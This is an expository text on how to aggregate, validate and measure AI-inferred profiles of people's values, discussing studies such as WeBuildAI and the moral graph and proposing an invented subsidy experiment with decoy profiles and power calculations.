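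The utilitarian and egalitarian rules that the first section used to combine people's values can also combine their satisfaction scores. A utilitarian rule picks the ranking with the highest total score, so safety first wins by 42 points to 40. An egalitarian rule picks the ranking whose least satisfied person scores highest, so the compromise wins by 4 to 1. Reporting the share of "satisfied" people does not avoid the choice between the two rules, because the winner depends on whether a 4 counts as satisfied.

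It also matters who the two unhappy people are. The average of 4.2 is a poor reason to go ahead if they own the only small businesses in the group and the rules would close small businesses, but a better one if they have unusual tastes and little at stake. Both decision rules also depend on one person's 4 meaning the same as another's, which is doubtful when some people rate more generously than others.

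The egalitarian rule protects minorities but is easier to manipulate than the utilitarian rule. In the first section's example, four people gave safety a weight of 0.8 and a fifth gave it 0.2, so the egalitarian consensus was 0.5. If the fifth person falsely reports 0, the consensus falls to 0.4, which is closer to the 0.2 he wants. It would still fall to 0.4 if a thousand honest people had reported 0.8. The utilitarian consensus stays at 0.8 whatever he reports. Liscio and colleagues warn about this weakness and call for research into ways of encouraging truthful reports.

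Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. If one person falsely rates the compromise 1 instead of 4, its average drops only to 3.7, but its lowest rating is now 1, so it no longer wins under the egalitarian rule. Organisers could reduce one person's power by averaging the ratings of, say, the least satisfied tenth of a large group. That would still protect a sizeable minority, but not a single person with a serious and honest objection.

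### Who gets a vote, and how large a vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a real organisation working through most of these choices. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff wanted an algorithm to recommend which organisation should get each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but sending it to poorer areas is more equitable.

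The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers trained a model of each participant's priorities on those choices. For each new donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives *m* − *k* points to the recipient in place *k* out of *m*, and the recipient with the most points wins. A human dispatcher makes the final decision.

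All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share was divided equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the six donors had fewer than two. Participants had sensible reasons for the unequal shares, such as the staff's knowledge of the whole operation. But with so few votes per donor, even a correct model of a donor's values had little effect on the result.

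All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. It matters which of the two is being judged. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the organisation less when she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. One donor thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a reasonable basis for trust, but he would not have it in a consultation where he never met the developers.

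The people who eat the food were not among the participants. The researchers explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm sent food to areas with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the human dispatchers, and over slightly shorter distances. The clients may well have approved, but the researchers did not ask them. The researchers also postponed measuring stakeholder satisfaction until after the system was in use.

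### A moral graph and its 89%

A much larger study combined values differently. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 500 people, representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, each discussed one of three contentious questions with a chatbot. One question was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a values card of the kind mentioned earlier.

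Participants then read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most people who judged a pair said yes, the system recorded a link from the first value to the second. These links formed a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links. The system ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which places a value higher if it was judged wiser than values that were themselves judged wiser than others.

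Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well. Another figure, 89%, is the best-known evidence that people can accept a collective result even if their own value does not win, but the sources describe it differently. The paper's abstract describes it as agreement that the final graph was fair, while an appendix describes it as the share of cases in which people endorsed a winning value over their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later described it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair.

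The researchers showed participants their own value and two of its neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. They then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position. A person could sincerely say yes without having an opinion on the other 82 values. The figure is good evidence that people accepted where their own value stood, but weaker evidence that they accepted the whole graph.

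GPT-4 had also written the stories so that each change in values would look like a gain in wisdom. The paper acknowledges that a convincing story might sway participants, which could have affected both the links and people's acceptance of them.

For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations with 300 people each on pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on other people's. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy that they compared. Its process differed from pol.is in several ways, including a personal interview, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage came from the graph. The researchers also did not ask whether they had consulted the right people, or what participants thought of an AI trained on the result.

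### Satisfaction and fairness can differ

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured satisfaction and procedural fairness separately. Each of its 746 participants helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities three times, on different topics. In one process, participants argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

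Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 for the single AI. Fairness did not differ significantly between speaking for themselves and having an agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so a small advantage for speaking for themselves is quite possible.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. This matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where agents gained 0.26 standard deviations over the single AI and direct participation gained 0.38. The same calculation gives 58% for the 10-point comparison at the end and 40% for ratings during the process. Estimates of how nearly an agent can replace a person therefore depend on when and how researchers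 measure satisfaction.

People generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. But Anthis and colleagues found that these judgements explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between having an agent and speaking in person. If the same is true of value inference, even a perfect profile of Amber would not fully make up for leaving her out of the discussion.

An agent's influence also depended on its instructions. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Somebody who knows this can gain influence without misreporting anything, so giving everyone one agent does not guarantee that everyone has an equal say.

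No participant in the study deliberated with another human or had to live with the budget. We do not know whether people would be as satisfied if real opponents outvoted them.

### Accepting a decision you lost

"Losers' consent" is political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. It is a harder test of a procedure than the approval of people who got what they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested it by asking 181 participants to vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then showing every participant a decision that went against them each time.

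Some participants first spent 45 minutes describing their experiences and beliefs to an AI interviewer. Some saw an interactive display of other participants' predicted positions, where they could listen to recordings of the experiences behind those positions. Others did both or neither. Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations but did not significantly increase their trust.

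The display's estimated effect on trust was smaller for people who had given an interview, at 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. This matters because a value inference system asks most of its participants for something similar to an interview. One person who gave an interview but did not see the display said that when a decision went the wrong way, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard."

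The decisions were also simulated. The researchers chose which profiles to display so that each decision looked like the will of the majority. Supporters of a proposal saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. One participant who had doubted the results became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had created the apparent majority by selecting them. A procedure can therefore seem more legitimate to the people who lost without being more legitimate, just as people can approve of a profile that is wrong.

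### When to stop

Organisers still have to decide when a result is good enough to act on. Liscio and colleagues compare this satisfaction criterion to *saturation* in qualitative research, the point at which further interviews add little new. They say organisers could consider whether stakeholders have validated each step, how much time and effort the process demands of them, and whether the results are levelling off. They do not say how to weigh these factors or where to set a threshold.

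The problem with averages recurs in validation. In the example of the ten participants, both rankings would pass a requirement that ratings average at least 4, but the safety-first ranking would fail a requirement that nobody rate the result below 3. Engineers cannot settle the threshold by collecting more data, because setting it is partly a decision about how much a minority's objection should count.

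Agreement can also come too early. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents drafted a written policy for simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers then switched to budgets because giving more to one priority means giving less to another. A consultation that asks people to approve a statement such as "safety and fairness both matter" could likewise meet its criterion at once without resolving anything.

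The effort required of participants limits how long any process can continue. The median participant finished the moral graph process in 15 minutes, while *WeBuildAI* asked for four or five individual sessions over a year. More sessions let people reconsider, but they also favour people with free time. Eight of the 23 *WeBuildAI* participants dropped out after one or two sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. The final algorithm still counted their models' votes, although they had left before the session where others compared two models of themselves and chose the better one.

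Dropping out is also the main reason to be careful with results that level off. Suppose, in another invented example, that a system shows people their profiles over three rounds and counts how many they correct:

| Round | People taking part | Profiles corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The number of corrections falls from 30 to 4, and the group ranking probably hardly moves in the last round. This does not establish saturation, because the people who stayed found errors as often as ever. Even if they had made corrections less often, the reason would be unclear, since tired participants correct less.

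Results can also be stable but wrong, such as a consistent ranking of a list that omits fairness. Asking what the list leaves out would then help more than another hundred rounds.

Asking whether further corrections could change the decision might be more practical. If a curfew would lose to another proposal whether the group ranks fairness second or fourth, the organisers can reject it without settling the ranking. This would save participants' time, but the organisers would still need to ask whether participants accept the decision.

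### Consent and dissent

Liscio and colleagues hold that a legitimate process needs the stakeholders' consent to the inference and a clear way for them to question its outcome. Consent to take part does not cover every later use of the results. Amber might agree to let an agent analyse her comments about school closures, but not to let it use the resulting profile in a consultation about taxes.

Liscio and colleagues also draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin for a broader idea of consent, based on whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether they gave permission. This could protect people who click "I agree" without reading. But it would be dangerous to let fit with values replace permission. If the system has misread Amber's values, it will also be wrong about what fits them, and her explicit refusal may be the only sign of the error.

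A channel for dissent should let people object to their profile, the group result or the procedure, since each objection calls for a different response. Fulay and colleagues' display had a button that let people disagree with their predicted position, which covers only the profile. Their participants also wanted a short explanation of why a proposal had failed and a way to revise it. *WeBuildAI* showed the dispatcher how each group of stakeholders had ranked a recommended recipient. This pleased the volunteer who had lost trust in the organisation, because the staff would see that others disagreed with them.

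People also need to be able to withdraw, but withdrawals can distort the measure of success. If the two people who gave the safety-first ranking a 1 leave and the organisers delete their ratings, its average rises from 4.2 to 5.0 although nobody has become more satisfied. The organisers should delete people's profiles on request, but still publish how many withdrew and any reasons they chose to give.

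## How to design a study that separates the measures

To tell accuracy, satisfaction and trust apart, researchers have to measure all three on the same people and the same profile, which the chatbot study did not do. They also have to change something that should affect one measure more than the others. If the measures always rise and fall together, they may be measuring the same thing.

McVay and de Visser point out that alignment work concentrates on training systems, but developers also need to find out whether the results are better and whether users trust them more. Cohn and colleagues, who worked in the same triage programme, say this is difficult partly because no established standard links a medic's decisions to particular attributes, and good, consistent data are hard to get. They therefore compared their attributes with established psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion.

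The researchers could not ask each person as many questions as an accurate profile seemed to need, so they used a *kernel density estimate*, which spreads each answer over nearby values and sums the results into a smooth curve. The curve fills the gaps between answers but adds no information, so a profile based on only a few answers is still rough.

Researchers also cannot assume that people prefer the system that performs best. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI teammates. More obscure measures, such as how varied the AI's actions were, predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

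### Two ways to score accuracy

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, studied how to measure the similarity between a person's aims and an artificial agent's. They represent aims as a reward function, a list of features with a weight for each, like the value weights in earlier sections. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman describes four metrics for cases where researchers cannot directly access a person's true reward function. An experiment and a factor analysis suggested that the metrics capture both *feature alignment* (how similar the features and weights are) and *policy alignment* (how similar the resulting behaviour is).

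One of the feature metrics, *feature ranking*, compares two rankings pair by pair:

FR = ordered pairs that appear in both rankings / ordered pairs that appear in either ranking

Five values form ten pairs. Suppose a profile orders eight of those pairs as the person does and reverses the other two. Each reversed pair counts twice, once in each order, so the two rankings contain 12 different ordered pairs and share eight of them. The score is 8/12, or 0.67. A random ranking would agree with the person on about five pairs and score 5/15, or 0.33, so a system that scores 0.33 may have learned nothing about the person.

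One of the policy metrics, *best demonstration*, scores a choice by how much it loses compared with the best one:

BD = 1 − [R(best) − R(chosen)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

R is the value of an option according to whichever reward function is the standard. Suppose a person's ratings of some policy options run from 5 to 40, and an agent using their profile picks one they rated 30. The score is 1 − 10/35, or 0.71. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed an earlier formula that divided by R(best) alone. That formula would give the worst option here a score of 1 − 35/40, or 0.13, while the later one gives it 0.

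The 2021 proposal also added feature and policy metrics into one overall score. The factor analysis is one reason to keep them separate, and a later experiment gives another. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) showed people simplified explanations of a reward function and tested how well they understood it. When the task was to cross a grid, explanations that lost more information about the rewards led to lower scores on both metrics. In two versions of this task, the correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for the feature metric (feature ranking) and −0.68 and −0.63 for the policy metric (best demonstration). When the task used colours and more complicated pictures, only the feature metric was significantly related to information loss. A person may therefore understand what an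 agent is rewarded for without being able to predict what it will do.

A policy metric can compare whole rankings of options as well as single choices. For example, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a score to compare an expert's preferences among courses of action with the preferences implied by a reward function. Only 11 people took part in its test of whether the score helps developers choose a reward function.

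### An invented study of an energy subsidy

The following protocol is an illustration that nobody has run. A town has money for a winter energy subsidy and wants to know what its residents care about. The candidate values are fairness, health, cost-effectiveness, environmental protection and self-determination. The town's options include a flat payment to every household, larger payments to poorer households, and grants for insulation.

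The first session takes 20 minutes. Residents rank the five values for this decision, then divide 100 points among five subsidy packages and explain their choices in writing. Next, they rate a second set of packages and answer a short trust scale about the system, which the researchers have described to them. The system receives the points and the written reasons. The researchers withhold the ranking and the second set of ratings from the system, because scoring it against its own input would be circular.

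Residents also answer a few factual questions, such as who would benefit from insulation grants. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback can reflect mistaken beliefs about how the world works, which standard learning methods can treat as preferences. A resident who wrongly thinks that only landlords can apply for insulation grants might oppose them as unfair, and the system might then infer that she cares little about the environment.

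The second session takes place a week later and lasts 25 minutes. The experiment includes only residents whose inferred profile agrees with their own ranking on at least eight of the ten pairs. A computer randomly assigns half of them to see that profile and half to see a decoy, which agrees with their ranking on only four pairs but is equally complimentary and well written. Within each group, half also see an explanation that quotes their comments. Explanations for the decoys have to be deliberate misreadings of those comments.

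The remaining residents see the faulty profiles the system actually produced for them. Comparing their reactions with reactions to the decoys would give some idea of whether real mistakes are harder to spot, though this comparison is not randomized.

All residents rate their satisfaction with the profile and answer the trust scale again. The town has also set aside €5,000 for small energy projects, and each resident can either vote on how to divide it or let an agent vote according to the profile. Voting takes about five minutes. Residents who delegate spend that time on an unrelated questionnaire, so that nobody delegates just to finish early. Finally, residents can correct their profile.

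**Third session (15 minutes, six weeks later).** Residents rank the values again before seeing anything else. They then look at the original profile, answer the satisfaction and trust questions again, and learn whether the profile was a decoy.

An ethics committee would need to look closely at this plan, because some residents would go six weeks with a false description of themselves. The researchers should state in the consent form that some profiles contain deliberate errors. This warning will probably make people more suspicious of even accurate profiles, so acceptance rates in the study would not apply directly to an ordinary consultation. Before the town counts the votes, the researchers should also replace any vote that an agent cast based on a decoy profile.

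### What would count for and against each measure

| Measure | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the resident's own ranking | Residents give nearly the same ranking six weeks later | Rankings change a lot, or move toward whichever profile the resident saw |
| Corrections | They bring decoys closer to the earlier ranking and leave accurate profiles mostly alone | Residents change both kinds of profile equally, or make accurate ones worse |
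| Satisfaction | It is clearly higher for accurate profiles, with or without an explanation | A good explanation makes decoys as popular as accurate profiles |
| Trust scale | It helps predict who delegates, even among equally satisfied residents | It predicts nothing that satisfaction does not already predict |
| Delegation | Residents delegate more often when the profile is accurate | They delegate equally often with accurate profiles and decoys |

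The results would be most informative where the measures disagree. Suppose residents are satisfied with decoy profiles that come with an explanation, correct few of the errors, and still refuse to let the agent vote. Their satisfaction would probably reflect the quality of the writing, and their refusal the extra care they took because the vote was real. If residents with accurate profiles are satisfied but rarely delegate, the profile may be fine and they may have another reason, such as wanting to vote in person.

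A change in a resident's ranking is ambiguous when the profile is accurate, because the resident may have learned something from it. If residents who saw decoys move toward the false ranking more than other residents do, the decoys have influenced them. A researcher who scored the decoys only against the final rankings would then overestimate the decoys' accuracy.

This design varies accuracy and explanations, but neither targets trust specifically. A third random assignment could do so if the organisers agreed to read comments from half the residents with names attached and the rest without, and told each resident beforehand which applied to them. Attaching names should lower trust in the system but leave satisfaction with the profile's description much the same. If both fell equally, the two questionnaires would probably be measuring one general impression. The main comparisons would not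 need more people, since each resident takes part in all of them.

Researchers should give the trust scale to residents who get no explanation as well as to those who do. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) planned to give an explanation to half their participants and to measure trust before and after the task only in that half. But doing the task might also change trust, so the other half would need the same two measurements to show how much of the change was due to the explanation.

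### How many people

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For a correlation r, a standard approximation is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z(r)]² + 3, where z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a relationship where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real correlation of the assumed size. For the correlation of .22 between alignment and trust in the military study, z(r) is 0.224 and n is about 160.

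In the subsidy study, a correlation of .22 means that trust differs by about 0.45 standard deviations between residents shown accurate profiles and residents shown decoys. With 160 people, 80 would see an accurate profile and 80 would see a decoy. If the inferred profile is accurate enough for two residents in three, the town has to recruit 240 people to enroll 160.

There are good reasons to recruit more people. The pilot study of civilians found a correlation of only .153, which would take about 333 people to detect. Testing whether explanations raise approval more for decoys than for accurate profiles would also take a much larger sample, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a gap of 0.45 standard deviations between those differences would take about 640 people, four times as many as detecting a single difference of that size.

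The figure of 160 refers to independent participants. McVay and colleagues based their correlation of .22 on 189 ratings from 63 medics, three from each. Treating all 189 ratings as independent gives a p-value of .002, which matches the one they report, but using a sample size of 63 gives about .08, which is not usually considered significant. The strength of the evidence could lie between the two. Three ratings from one medic share that medic's general level of trust, so they provide less information about medics in general than ratings from three different medics would. But each medic rated systems with different degrees of alignment, and comparing those ratings within one person is informative. We can't tell from the published p-value alone whether the analysis accounted for the repeated ratings.

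Each person in Sanneman and colleagues' grid experiment completed two versions of the task. To allow for these repeated measurements, the researchers analysed both versions together with a *mixed-effects model*, which gives each person their own baseline. The subsidy study avoids most of the problem by showing each resident one profile. Its repeated ratings six weeks later would still need such a model, because two ratings from each of 160 residents are not 320 independent ratings.

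### Hazards in running it

People's answers can depend on the order of the questions. A resident who has just said that she trusts the agent may delegate to stay consistent, so half the residents should choose whether to delegate before they see the trust scale. Residents should rate their satisfaction before they make corrections, because people tend to assume that their corrections have improved a system. In the first session, residents who rank the values before writing their reasons may write reasons that fit their ranking, which would make the system look more accurate than it would be in normal use. The researchers should randomise that order too and check whether it affects the results.

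The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. "How well does this profile capture what matters to you?" implies that the profile captures at least some of it. It is better to ask whether the profile fits, fits only in some places or does not fit, and to let residents say that they cannot tell. Practice examples can also suggest an answer. Sanneman and colleagues first showed participants examples of correct answers, which is sensible when a task has correct answers. But in the subsidy study, an example of somebody approving a profile would show residents what the researchers hoped to hear. Anyone who talks to residents should also not know which of them have a decoy.

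Dissatisfied people may leave the study, and more may leave one group than the other. Suppose that 60 of the 80 residents with accurate profiles rate their satisfaction at 4 out of 5 and the other 20 at 2, while the 80 residents with decoys split evenly between 4 and 2. The averages are 3.5 and 3.0. Before the last session, ten dissatisfied residents leave the first group and 30 leave the second. The averages among those who remain are 3.7 and 3.6, so the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 even though nobody has changed their rating.

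People who leave before the second session bias the comparison less, because they do not yet know which profile they would have seen. The researchers should therefore use the second session for their main result, report how many people later left each group, and send a single question to those who leave, asking why.

Payment is another hazard. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid crowd workers made decisions with AI. Researchers mentioned base pay in 83 of them and described both base pay and a bonus in 47, but most often gave no reason for the amount. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the stakes the task is supposed to represent as participants' main motive. A worker who earns the same for any answer has little reason to read a profile closely.

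A bonus for good performance helps in some studies. Sanneman and colleagues paid participants $7 or $10 and gave the best performers another $20. A bonus would be a mistake in the subsidy study, because rewarding residents for agreeing with the profile, or for finding its errors, would pay them to give a particular answer. They should get a fixed sum for their time, with a larger share for the last session to encourage them to return. The vote on the €5,000 would give them a reason to be careful.

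Explanations also take effort to read. In the combined results from the two versions of the grid task, more complex explanations were associated with a higher mental workload. If residents who get explanations are less satisfied, they may just be tired from reading them, so it is worth adding a short question about effort.

### What it costs and what to cut

Each of the 240 residents would spend an hour on the study, split over three sessions. The sessions would average 20 minutes, comparable to the two surveys by Sanneman and colleagues, which took 19.5 and 28 minutes on average. The researchers would have considerable work to do, particularly writing plausible false explanations and checking that each decoy is as wrong as intended.

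A small team should drop the explanations first. With 160 people, the study has little chance of showing whether explanations help decoys more than they help accurate profiles, and the false explanations take the most work to prepare. The team could cut the third session next. It would no longer learn whether approval lasts or whether a decoy changes people's rankings, but it could tell residents the truth the same day. A three-item trust scale could replace a longer one if the team only needs to know whether trust differs between the groups.

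The decoys and the ranking recorded beforehand should stay, because approval is very hard to interpret without them. The vote should stay too if the town can provide the money, since it is the only measure of what residents do when their choice has consequences.

A team that can find only about 40 suitable residents could show each of them both an accurate profile and a decoy, in random order. Comparing two ratings from the same person removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. If those ratings correlate at 0.5, about 40 people are enough to detect the same difference of 0.45 standard deviations. However, seeing both profiles makes the decoy easier to spot, and in a real consultation a resident would see only one.
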